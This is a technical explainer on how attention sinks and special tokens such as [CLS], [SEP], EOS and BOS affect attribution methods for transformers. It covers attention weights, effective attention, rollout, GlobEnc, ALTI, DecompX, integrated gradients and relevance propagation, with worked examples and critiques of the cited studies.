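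Kobayashi and colleagues applied this score to BERT-base, using the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had prepared. [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas again had large weights, but their contributions were generally small. For [SEP], the vector $f(x)$ tended to be shorter where the token's weight was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. These results support Clark and colleagues' view that [SEP] is mostly a no-op sink in BERT, which they had inferred from small gradients without measuring the vectors.

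The correction also changes the scores of ordinary words. In BERT, common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of $f(x)$, but 0.06 with the attention weight. If "the" and "ailments" receive equal weights, "ailments" will therefore usually have the higher length-based score.

However, lengths leave out direction, and terms that point in opposite directions cancel. If the two words' terms in the example were exactly opposed, they would add up to zero and the head's whole output would be the separator's 0.08, but the separator would still score only 29 per cent. A long term may also point in a direction that has no effect on later layers, or that makes the model's answer less likely.

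### Effective attention

Attention weights are also ambiguous in long texts, because different weights can give exactly the same output. Each head in BERT-base has value vectors of 64 numbers, so a text of 128 tokens puts 128 vectors into a 64-dimensional space, where many must be combinations of the others. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that, in such cases, infinitely many sets of weights generally produce the same output, even if the weights must be positive and sum to one.

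*Effective attention*, which the same paper introduced, keeps only the part of the weights that affects the output. Let $A$ be the matrix of a head's attention weights, with one row per attending position, and let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_i)$. The head's output is $AT$, and $A$ splits into two parts:

$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel} T = 0, \qquad AT = A^{\perp} T$$

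The method finds $A^{\parallel}$ by projecting each row of $A$ onto the set of weightings that $T$ maps to zero. The remainder, $A^{\perp}$, is the effective attention. If each vector in the example is a single number, 0.1 for the separator and 1 for each word, the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of 0.28. The effective weights, about 0.014, 0.139 and 0.139, give the same output. Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they cannot be read as proportions.

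On the Wikipedia passages, the large peak at [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared from the effective attention. But when a text has fewer tokens than each value vector has dimensions, the method generally removes nothing. In the nine-token sentence about the doctor, [SEP] would keep its full weight even if its value vector were a thousand times shorter than the others.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested effective attention on BERT models that they had fine-tuned for five language-understanding tasks. They used an image classifier to sort attention maps by visual pattern. On a paraphrase task, the share of maps with only vertical stripes fell from 32 to 13 per cent when they switched to effective attention. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, it fell only from 18 to 15 per cent.

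They also examined how much attention [CLS] gave to different kinds of token in the last layer. With effective attention, [SEP] no longer dominated, except in SST-2. Punctuation also received less weight, while nouns, verbs and pronouns received more. The short sentences in SST-2 may explain the exception, since effective attention removes less from short texts.

In Sun and Marasović's study, attention to [CLS] hardly changed, although Kobayashi and colleagues had found that [CLS] contributes little. The two studies may not conflict. Kobayashi and colleagues used BERT before fine-tuning, whereas Sun and Marasović used classifiers trained to predict from [CLS], and this training could have made the value vectors of [CLS] more useful. The methods also measure different things, because an effective weight leaves out the length of the vector it multiplies.

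### End-of-sequence tokens in translation

A translation model usually has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. The decoder reads the source through cross-attention, where the queries come from the translation so far and the keys and values come from the encoder. Researchers have long used cross-attention to align words, such as "Bericht" in a German sentence with "report" in its English translation.

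Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a German-to-English model and found that many English words aligned with the EOS token or the final full stop of the German sentence. In the layer with the best alignments, these cases accounted for about 61 per cent of alignment errors. The value vector of EOS had almost zero length in every head. In five training runs from different random starting points, one of the two final tokens always had a near-zero value vector. It was usually EOS, but in one run it was the full stop, so a rule that removes only special tokens would have missed the sink in that model.

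The decoder seems to use these tokens to avoid using the source. Cross-attention adds its output to the residual stream, which contains information about the translation so far. When most of the weight goes to a near-zero vector, cross-attention adds almost nothing, and the next word depends mainly on the words before it, as when "gentlemen" follows "ladies and". Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that for 49 per cent of prepositions and similar words, more than half the attention went to the final tokens, compared with 7 per cent of numbers and 5 per cent of auxiliary verbs. A number in the translation usually has to come from the source, but grammar and the preceding words often determine a preposition.

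Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, measured the contribution of the residual stream alongside those of the source tokens. In almost every layer, the residual stream contributed more when EOS received more attention, while EOS itself contributed almost nothing. A high weight on EOS therefore indicates that the source matters little for the next word, and it is misleading to read it as an alignment.

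Both studies compared their alignments with human ones. The alignment error rate measures disagreement with the human annotators, so lower is better:

| How the alignment uses cross-attention | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% |
| Lengths of weighted value vectors | 41.4% |
| Attention weights, with EOS and final punctuation masked | 39.3% |
| Closeness of each contribution to the layer's output | 38.8% |
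| Masking, with each head weighted by its gradients | 38.5% |

Masking the final tokens gave fewer errors than measuring vector lengths, but this does not make it more faithful. If the decoder produces "gentlemen" without using the source, a masked map still aligns it with a German word that may have contributed almost nothing. The error rate is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the human annotators marked which words correspond in meaning.

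The same pattern appears in a much larger multilingual model. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied a version of Meta's NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters, which translates between 200 languages. They translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. On average, special tokens took about 83 per cent of cross-attention, almost all of it on EOS. Punctuation took about 3 per cent, the tags that identify a language about 2 per cent, and the words themselves about 12 per cent. With German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, the words received 17 to 20 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives 30 to 35 per cent for words and 40 to 45 per cent for language tags, which contradicts its own table.)

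Mutisya and Mugane recommend setting the weights on special tokens, language tags and punctuation to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. After this filtering, what they call similarity rose from 37 to 71 per cent, and they concluded that unfiltered maps understate similarity by nearly half. But they measure similarity as the cosine between a sentence's average attention and perfectly even attention, so removing one dominant token will normally raise it. In the three-token example, dropping the separator raises the cosine from 0.71 to 1 without adding any information about the words.

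Rescaling also hides how much attention EOS received. If EOS receives a weight of 0.99 and two words receive 0.006 and 0.004, the words' filtered weights are 0.6 and 0.4. They would be the same if those had been the original weights and EOS had received nothing. EOS is likely a no-op sink in NLLB-200, but this is not established because Mutisya and Mugane did not measure value vectors. It would be safer to report the weight on EOS next to the filtered map.

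### Attention rollout across layers

The methods so far explain one layer. By the second layer, however, the vector at the position of "doctor" already contains information from other tokens, so attention to that position is not simply attention to the word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer, gives half the weight to the residual stream, and multiplies the results:

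$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents each position keeping its own vector. The entry $R_{ti}$ is the score of input token $i$ for the final vector at position $t$. The matrix product adds up all the routes from $i$ to $t$, each weighted by the product of the weights of its steps.

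Multiplying the layers makes a sink's share grow. Suppose a separator attends only to itself, and each of two words gives 0.8 of its attention to the separator and 0.1 to each word. In the order separator, first word, second word, every layer has the matrix

$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.55 & 0.05 \\ 0.4 & 0.05 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the separator's score for the first word's position is 0.4. After two layers it is

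$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.55 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.64$$

Each layer moves another 40 per cent of the remaining score to the separator, and none of it moves back. After $L$ layers the separator has $1 - 0.6^L$ of the total, which is 99.8 per cent in a 12-layer model. The separator's value vector does not affect this result, so rollout would attribute almost the whole prediction to the separator even if that vector were zero.

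Generative models have a similar problem even without sinks. The first token can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it stays there. Suppose every position in a three-token text attends equally to all the positions it can see. After two layers, rollout from the last position gives 0.32 to the first token and 0.24 to the second, although the last position attends equally to both in each layer. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for how many tokens each position can see.

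*AtMan* (2023), which introduced a perturbation method for generative models, found that rollout produced large artefacts in a different place. When the input was an image, rollout assigned much of the score to the last two image patches, possibly because the model cannot attend to later positions. On a question-answering task, rollout's average precision in locating the answer was 23 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for AtMan.

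Rollout worked well in Abnar and Zuidema's main experiment, where a small model had to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, rollout's correlation with occlusion scores was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. But on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned for SST-2, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13. Researchers still use rollout, though *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes it as a summary of how attention could spread information, not as the exact evolution of the model's vectors.

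### Adding the rest of the layer

Rollout assumes that the residual stream and attention are equally important in every layer. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, replaced this assumption with measurements. Before normalisation, the contribution of position $i$ to position $t$ in one layer is the vector

$$c_{t \leftarrow i} = \sum_{h} \alpha^{h}_{ti}\, v^{h}_i W^{h}_O + [i = t]\, x_t$$

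The sum runs over the heads $h$, and the last term adds the residual stream when a position contributes to itself. GlobEnc passes this vector through the layer's two normalisation steps, takes its length, and combines the layers by multiplication, as rollout does. GlobEnc leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network.

Modarressi and colleagues compared versions of the method on BERT, using the correlation between their scores and gradient-based scores on SST-2:

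| What the score includes | Correlation on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 |
| Lengths of weighted value vectors | 0.44 |
| Lengths and the residual stream | 0.73 |
| Lengths, the residual stream and the first normalisation | −0.21 |
| Lengths, the residual stream and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Adding only the first normalisation ruined the scores, so including more of the model does not automatically improve an explanation. Normalisation rescales a vector and multiplies each of its numbers by a learned weight. In BERT, a few of these weights are extreme, and those in the first normalisation tend to counteract those in the second. A method that includes only the first therefore exaggerates a few numbers in each vector.

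Using vector lengths also slows the growth of a sink's share across layers, but doesn't stop it. Suppose each word in the earlier example has a residual vector of length 1 that points the same way as the other terms. The separator then contributes 0.08 out of 1.28, or about 6 per cent, to a word's position in each layer. Multiplying the layers together raises its share to 12 per cent after two layers and 54 per cent after twelve. This result is reasonable only if the separator's small contributions keep pointing in the same direction, because GlobEnc adds them up even if they cancel from layer to layer.

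The correlations in the table are also limited as evidence of faithfulness, because the reference scores come from another attribution method, which multiplies each embedding by its gradient. Two methods can agree because both are wrong in the same way. The correlation of 0.77 is evidence that GlobEnc resembles this kind of gradient score, but it does not establish that either is faithful.

In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) used deletion tests instead. They removed up to half of each text in order of score and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. On SST-2, the average fall was 0.07 for rollout, 0.17 for GlobEnc, 0.20 to 0.22 for gradient methods and 0.32 for their own method, ALTI.

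ALTI measures how close each contribution is to the layer's output, and so takes direction into account. If $y_t$ is the output of the attention block (attention, residual stream and first normalisation) and $T_{ti}$ is the part of it that comes from position $i$, then the score before rescaling is

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_t \rVert_1 - \lVert y_t - T_{ti} \rVert_1\big)$$

The subscript 1 means that a vector's length is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which gives extreme entries less influence than squaring them would. If a sink's contribution is zero, the two lengths are equal and its score is zero.

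Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1.9). Their lengths are almost equal, so a length-based method gives each about a third of the credit. The second and third nearly cancel, so the vectors sum to an output of (2, 0.1). ALTI gives all the credit to the first token because its vector is close to the output. These scores describe the output well, but they don't show what would happen if a token were missing. Without the second token's vector, the output would be (2, −1.9).

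GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each contribution to a single number in every layer and stop before the classifier, so they cannot separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the whole vectors instead. It divides the vector at every position into one part for each input token and carries these parts through all the layers and the classifier. The final scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the model's score for each class.

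The feed-forward network makes it difficult to divide the output among tokens because its activation function is not linear. For each input $z$ to the activation function $g$, DecompX multiplies every token's part by the same slope, $g(z)/z$, so that the parts add up to the correct output. But suppose a word contributes 3 and [SEP] contributes −4 to a unit that turns every negative number into zero. The total is −1, so the slope is zero and both tokens get a score of zero, even though the unit would have output 3 without [SEP].

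The scores also depend on how the method treats biases, which are learned vectors that a layer adds whatever the input. A bias belongs to no token, so there is no uniquely correct way to share it. DecompX divides it according to how strongly each token's part aligns with it:

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_k|}{\sum_j |b \cdot z_j|}$$

Here $b$ is the bias, $z_k$ is the part from token $k$, and $\omega_k$ is the token's share. Modarressi and colleagues report that [SEP] gets a disproportionately high score if the method ignores biases, and that including them corrects this. In their example, the tokens rank in the same order either way.

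A deletion test on SST-2 replaced the tokens each method scored highest with [MASK]. Probability fell by an average of 0.63 for DecompX, 0.42 for ALTI, 0.34 for integrated gradients and 0.31 for GlobEnc. This is good evidence for DecompX's ranking of words, but the test never removed special tokens, so it provides no evidence about DecompX's scores for [CLS] and [SEP].

### Learning which heads to trust

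BERT and its relatives produced most of these results. For generative models, some newer methods use ablations, which remove parts of the input, to learn how far to trust each head. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2, which scores a source, such as a sentence in a document, with a weighted sum over all the heads:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar\alpha_{\ell h}(s)$$

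Here $\bar\alpha_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the same for every text. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, each time hiding a random set of about half the sources from all the heads. They chose the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining sources predicted how likely the model was to produce its original answer.

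After this training, AT2 needs no further ablations. On Llama 3.1 8B it takes less than half the time of one run of the model. Its scores were about as good as those of a method that runs many ablations for each new text. A plain average of all the heads did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. AT2 also identified which intermediate thoughts influenced the final answer of a reasoning model from DeepSeek.

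AT2 deals with sinks partly by letting users choose which sources to score. These are normally sentences or tokens from a document or from the model's thoughts, so BOS and the chat markers can be left out. The explanation then omits the attention they receive, but AT2 does not rescale the rest to sum to one. A head that puts almost all its weight on BOS therefore adds little to any source's score unless its coefficient is large. A cruder limitation is that each head has one coefficient for all texts, even if it is idle in most and decisive in a few.

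*Sentinel* (2025), a method for shortening long prompts, trains a small classifier on the attention weights of a small language model to predict which sentences are relevant to a question. The classifier gives negative weight to some heads dominated by sinks, so more attention from one of these heads lowers a sentence's predicted relevance. A linear classifier can use a negative weight on one head to offset a positive weight on another that behaves similarly, so a negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that the head suppresses the sentence.

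*DePass* (2025) extends DecompX's approach to generative models and requires no training. It splits the model's internal vectors into parts, which can represent input tokens or model components, and carries these parts through a single forward pass while keeping the attention weights and feed-forward activations fixed.

### Effects on where other tokens attend

Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out one way in which a token can affect the output. If the vectors entering a layer change slightly, the output of a head changes by

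$$da_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, df(x_i) + \sum_i d\alpha_{ti}\, f(x_i)$$

The first sum covers changes in what the head copies, and the second covers changes in where it attends. Kobayashi and colleagues' lengths, GlobEnc, ALTI, DecompX and DePass all treat the attention weights as fixed. They can measure how much of the output a token supplied, but not how much it influenced the weights on other tokens.

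*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) has the same limitation, although its method, Value Zeroing, changes the model's computation directly. It sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the layer's output vectors change, including the effect of the feed-forward network. The attention weights are left unchanged, so a no-op sink gets a score close to zero.

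Removing a sink moves its attention weight to other tokens. These methods miss that effect, which can be larger than the one they measure. In the example with two words, the separator's term has length 0.08, but removing the separator raises the maximum length of the vector that the words can add from 0.2 to 1. AT2 can reflect such effects for the sources it scores, because its training ablations hide tokens from the softmax and let the remaining weights change. However, if the user does not include BOS among the sources, AT2 does not estimate the effect of BOS.

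## Special tokens in gradient and relevance methods

Gradient methods do not treat attention weights as fixed. A gradient includes a token's effect on where a head attends, but this does not keep high scores off special tokens. Take the earlier head with a sink (comparison score 5, value vector of length 0.05) and four content tokens (comparison score 0, length 1). If all the value vectors point the same way, the head's output $a$ is about 0.075, and it changes with the comparison score $s_i$ of token $i$ at the rate

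$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i\,(v_i - a)$$

The head's output changes at a rate of −0.024 with respect to the sink's comparison score and 0.006 with respect to each content token's score. Raising the sink's score reduces the head's output because it takes weight away from the content tokens. The output is four times as sensitive to the sink's score as to any content token's score, even though the head copies almost nothing from the sink.

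A large gradient on a special token can therefore accurately reflect the model's computation. In other cases, the token's score depends mostly on how the method turns gradients into scores and on the baseline it uses.

### From gradients to scores

Let $F$ be the output to explain and $e_i$ the embedding of token $i$. Besides integrated gradients, the most common gradient scores are the gradient norm and gradient times input:

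$$\text{norm}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert, \qquad \text{input}_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}$$

Integrated gradients instead takes the dot product of $e_i - e'_i$ with the average gradient along the path, where $e'_i$ is the token's embedding in the baseline. Software approximates that average with a limited number of steps.

The gradient norm measures the largest effect that a tiny change of a given size in the embedding could have. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. The other two scores can be positive or negative.

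Some researchers multiply the gradient and the embedding element by element, then take the L2 norm of the result instead of its sum. This can change a token's rank. If two elements contribute 3 and −3, the sum is 0 but the norm is about 4.2. Integrated gradients also loses completeness when the norm is used.

### The baseline decides the special token's score

Suppose a model's output is $f = s \cdot w$, where $s$ represents a special token and $w$ a word. When $s = 2$ and $w = 3$, the output is 6, and the gradient is 3 for the special token and 2 for the word.

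| Method | Special token | Word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, both set to 0 in the baseline | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, special token kept at 2 in the baseline | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Both versions of integrated gradients satisfy completeness, because the output is 0 on either baseline. With the zero baseline, the numbers for the special token and the word grow together along the path, and each receives half the credit. The other baseline keeps the special token fixed and changes only the word, so the word receives all the credit.

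The second baseline suits most uses of BERT, since every input contains [CLS] and [SEP] and a reader wants to know what the text adds. It gives the special token a score of 0 because $e_i - e'_i$ is 0, as it is for any token that is the same in the input and the baseline. The special token still affects the output, which would be 0 if $s$ were 0.

Anyone who copies a tutorial's baseline also copies its treatment of special tokens. *Bert SQUAD Interpret*, a tutorial for the popular attribution library Captum, explains a BERT model that searches a passage for answers to questions. It uses [PAD] as the reference token and defines [CLS] and [SEP] for use in both the inputs and the baselines. A companion tutorial on attention matrices, *Bert SQUAD Interpret2*, does the same. When [CLS] and [SEP] are in the same positions in the input and the baseline, their word embeddings get a score of exactly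 0, however the model uses them.

BERT also adds embeddings for each token's position and for which of the two texts it belongs to. The first tutorial builds baselines for these too, so a special token can still get some attribution if either embedding differs between the input and the baseline.

Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret* describes padding as one of the most commonly used references for tokens. Padding is convenient, but software normally blocks attention to it during training, so a model that attends to a row of [PAD] tokens may respond in ways that have little to do with missing information.

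### A direct route to the output

If the baseline replaces [CLS] as well, [CLS] can get a large score because the classifier takes its answer from the final vector at that position. Leaving out normalisation, that vector is

$$r^{(L)}_{\text{CLS}} = e_{\text{CLS}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_j a^{(\ell)}_{\text{CLS},j} + m^{(\ell)}_{\text{CLS}}\Big)$$

The embedding of [CLS] is one of the terms in this sum. A word's embedding can reach the final vector only through attention, so every route from it includes at least one attention weight or a change in one. The [CLS] embedding also produces the first query at that position, which helps determine what information from the words reaches it.

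Scores for the connections between [CLS] and other tokens can show where the evidence for a prediction came from, but a score for [CLS] as an input cannot, because its input embedding is the same for every text. *Self-Attention Attribution* draws trees that trace information from the words to the prediction, with [CLS] as the end point. It reports that almost all connections between [CLS] and other tokens in the last layer had positive scores.

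In a generative model, the last input token has the direct route to the output. In a chat model, that token is usually part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the first word of an answer may depend heavily on a token that the user did not type.

When other tokens follow BOS, it can affect the output only through attention, which can happen in every layer. BOS can normally attend only to itself, so the text after it cannot change its vector. *BOS Summary* (2026) compared the BOS vector across inputs in two models and found it nearly constant. When the paper altered BOS's own attention in one layer to make its vector depend on the input, other tokens attended to BOS less. In Gemma models that take images, most of the freed attention went to the image, while in Qwen3-VL it went to the question and the instruction. In an unmodified model, a high score on BOS means that the output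 depends on a nearly constant vector, and the score does not point to any part of the text.

### Integrated gradients near the zero baseline

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline starts from an input unlike any the language model was trained on, and the first steps on the path away from it are also unlike the training inputs. *Jacobian Scopes* gives an example of what can go wrong in Llama 3.2. The gradient norm for the prediction "liberal" is highest on the word "Columbia", but integrated gradients gives disproportionate credit to the earliest tokens, which obscures "Columbia".

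The researchers plotted the gradients at several points along the path from the baseline to the real input. About 1 per cent of the way along, the gradients were large and overwhelmingly concentrated on the earliest tokens, and they fell roughly exponentially with position. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. At the real input, the gradients matched the ordinary gradient norm by definition. Integrated gradients gives every point equal weight, so the large gradients near the baseline dominated the result.

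Normalisation probably accounts for some of their size. Llama rescales each vector to a standard length before its first attention layer. If $N$ is this operation and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered, then

$$N(\alpha e) = N(e), \qquad N'(\alpha e) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha} N'(e)$$

The derivative of the normalisation step is 20 times as large one twentieth of the way along the path as it is at the real input. In practice, a small constant in the formula limits this growth.

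This would magnify the gradients of all tokens, so it does not explain why the earliest ones dominate. *Jacobian Scopes* attributes their dominance to attention sinks. More equal attention could also contribute. Once the constant outweighs the embeddings, queries and keys shrink and the attention weights become more equal. In the earlier rollout example, equal attention was enough to favour the first token over the second. The plots show gradients, not attention weights, so we cannot use them to tell the two explanations apart.

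A deletion test gives a broader comparison. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with padding tokens and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token changed. They combined the three results into one number, and a more negative number means that the method found more influential tokens. The following results are for 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a test in which the last word depends on the whole passage:

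| Model | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.61 | −1.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.32 | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.51 | −2.06 | −2.06 | −2.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.54 | −1.80 | −1.81 | −1.73 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.63 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.25 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Integrated gradients is far worse than gradient times input on Llama 3.2 3B, but the two methods score almost the same on both Qwen2.5 models. German-to-English translation shows the same contrast, with −0.70 against −1.02 on Llama 3.2 3B and −1.80 for both methods on Qwen2.5 3B. The damage from a zero baseline therefore seems to depend on the model. There are no separate results for the first tokens, so the Llama results are consistent with the sink explanation but don't confirm it.

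For Gemma, the result depends on what replaces the deleted tokens. With zero vectors instead of padding, integrated gradients scored −0.69 on Gemma 3 1B and gradient times input scored −1.56. But on translation with Gemma 3 4B, also with zero vectors, integrated gradients had the best score of any method, −1.34. Given these figures, the general conclusion in *Jacobian Scopes* that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models is too strong, though integrated gradients does take about 20 times as much computation as the gradient norm.

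The paper's own methods use no baseline. They generalise the gradient norm by choosing a direction $u$ in the space of the model's final vector $y$:

$$\text{influence}_i = \left\lVert u^{\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

If $u$ is the output matrix's row for one vocabulary entry, this is the norm of the gradient of that entry's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change most alters the whole predicted distribution, and Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, which controls how confident the prediction is. One of the paper's three methods had the best or joint best average in all 12 padding tests. Dropping the baseline removes one source of distortion, but Temperature Scope also gave raised scores to early tokens when Llama continued a sequence of random numbers, and the researchers again suspected sinks.

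Further evidence comes from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). They built 2,000 inputs, each containing a story, then a science passage, then a question that the science passage answers. Their measure subtracts the credit on the story from the credit on the science passage. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, so the irrelevant story received more credit. This fits a bias towards early tokens, but the story always came first, so reversing the order would have been a better test. The scores for Qwen2.5 (−0.31) and a Llama model (−0.28) were close, whereas their results in the deletion tests were not.

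These figures warrant caution. Pramanik and colleagues define the credit in each example to sum to 1, so no result should exceed 1, but their own method, HETA, scores up to 5.10. HETA adds a measure of the output's curvature to the effect of masking a token, then multiplies the sum by a factor based on attention and value vectors. A no-op sink has a short value vector, which would make this factor small, so its HETA score could be low even if masking it changed the output substantially.

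### A trained mask as the baseline

A better baseline would be one that the model has learned to interpret as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses such a baseline for Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model. The training procedure picks a probability between 0 and 1, replaces each token with [MASK] at that probability, and trains the model to recover the original text. The number of missing tokens therefore ranges from a few to nearly all of them.

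Madsen and colleagues compute integrated gradients from the [MASK] embedding to the real token's embedding. They argue that ordinary generative models have no equivalent baseline, because these models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

In training, a token is either "doctor" or [MASK], the two ends of this path, and never a vector between them, so gradients along the path could still be large and misleading. Madsen and colleagues illustrate the input scores with an example, but their four interpretability metrics all concern the model's internal concepts and do not measure whether the input scores are faithful. The argument for this baseline therefore rests on how the model was trained, without a deletion test to support it.

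BERT also has a trained [MASK] token, but its original training masked at most about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text, so a baseline in which every word is [MASK] would still be unusual. BERT's training never masked [CLS] and [SEP], so they would have to stay unchanged in the baseline, and integrated gradients would give them a score of 0.

### Integrating over attention weights

*Self-Attention Attribution* leaves the embeddings alone and varies the attention weights instead. For a head with weight matrix $A_h$ in a layer whose weights are $A$, the scores are

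$$\text{Attr}(A_h) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline is a layer in which no token attends to any other, and 20 steps approximate the integral. Each score belongs to a connection between two positions, not to a token.

The finding that [SEP] gets large attention weights but little credit comes from one illustrated head and one pair of sentences. BERT classified the pair as a contradiction, and most of the credit went to connections between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second. A short value vector for [SEP] would explain its low credit, because it makes the gradient for the attention weight small along the whole path. Clark and colleagues had measured the same kind of gradient only at the real weights.

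In a wider test, removing the two heads with the highest attribution scores in each layer sharply reduced accuracy, while removing heads according to their average attention had less effect. This supports the method's choice of heads but does not directly test the scores on [SEP].

The method also treats the attention weights as independent of one another. Halfway along the path, the weights from each position sum to 0.5, and lowering the weight on [SEP] does not raise the weight on any word. If the method is explaining one head's output and all the head's value vectors point the same way, the scores equal the lengths of the weighted value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed. Like those lengths, the scores can be low for [SEP] even when it has a large effect on where the head attends.

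### How relevance propagation works

Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids a path through unfamiliar inputs by working backwards from one real prediction. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it to transformers that translate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the logit of the predicted token as the total relevance.
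2. Divide the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron $j$ among its inputs, so that input $i$ gets $v_{ij}R_j$ and the shares $v_{ij}$ sum to one.
3. Add up everything that each input receives from the neurons it feeds into.
4. Repeat this down to the embeddings, and add up the relevance of all the numbers in each token's embedding.

Because the shares sum to one, the total relevance stays constant. In a translation model, each decoder layer passes some relevance to the encoder, but the scores of all source and previously translated tokens still sum to the logit.

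The main difficulty is choosing how to divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2, so its output is 2, and its relevance is also 2. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the signed contributions gives 3, 1 and −2. Voita and colleagues instead counted only positive contributions, which gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0. If a special token had supplied the −2, it would count as evidence against the output under the first rule and as irrelevant under the second. They chose the second rule because heat maps from a version that gave negative contributions equal importance did not show reasonable patterns. This is a judgement of plausibility and does not show that the rule is more faithful.

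Softmax needs a different rule because it is not a weighted sum. Voita and colleagues approximated it with a straight line, using zero as the reference point. For a softmax weight $f$ that depends on $n$ comparison scores $x_i$, the contribution of each score is

$$z_i = \frac{f(0)}{n} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, x_i$$

In the five-token example, the sink's weight would be 0.2 if all the comparison scores were zero, so the first term gives each token 0.04. The second term adds 0.128 for the sink and nothing for the others. The sink's comparison score therefore gets 51 per cent of the relevance of the sink's weight, and each content token's score gets 12 per cent. The contributions add up to only 0.33, although the actual weight is 0.97, because softmax is nearly flat at such a high weight. The shares always sum to one, so their total does not show whether the approximation is accurate.

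### The end-of-sentence token in translation

Voita and colleagues trained an English-to-French model on a million sentence pairs and explained its output on 1,000 others. The source sentences all had 20 tokens, to make positions comparable. The end-of-sentence token influenced the translation much more than any other source token. The final punctuation mark and the last content token also had more influence than the rest. The researchers suggest the model may use these tokens to determine the distance to the end of the sentence or the sentence's tone, but they did not test this.

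This can be consistent with the near-zero value vectors that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found for the same kind of token in a German-to-English model, because the two methods measure different things. A value vector's length measures what the decoder can copy directly from the end-of-sentence position through one cross-attention head, whereas relevance propagation follows every route back to the token's embedding. In the encoder, other source positions can attend to the end-of-sentence token and pass its information to the decoder through the value vectors of ordinary words. Relevance also passes through the attention weights, so the token can receive relevance for changing where a head attends.

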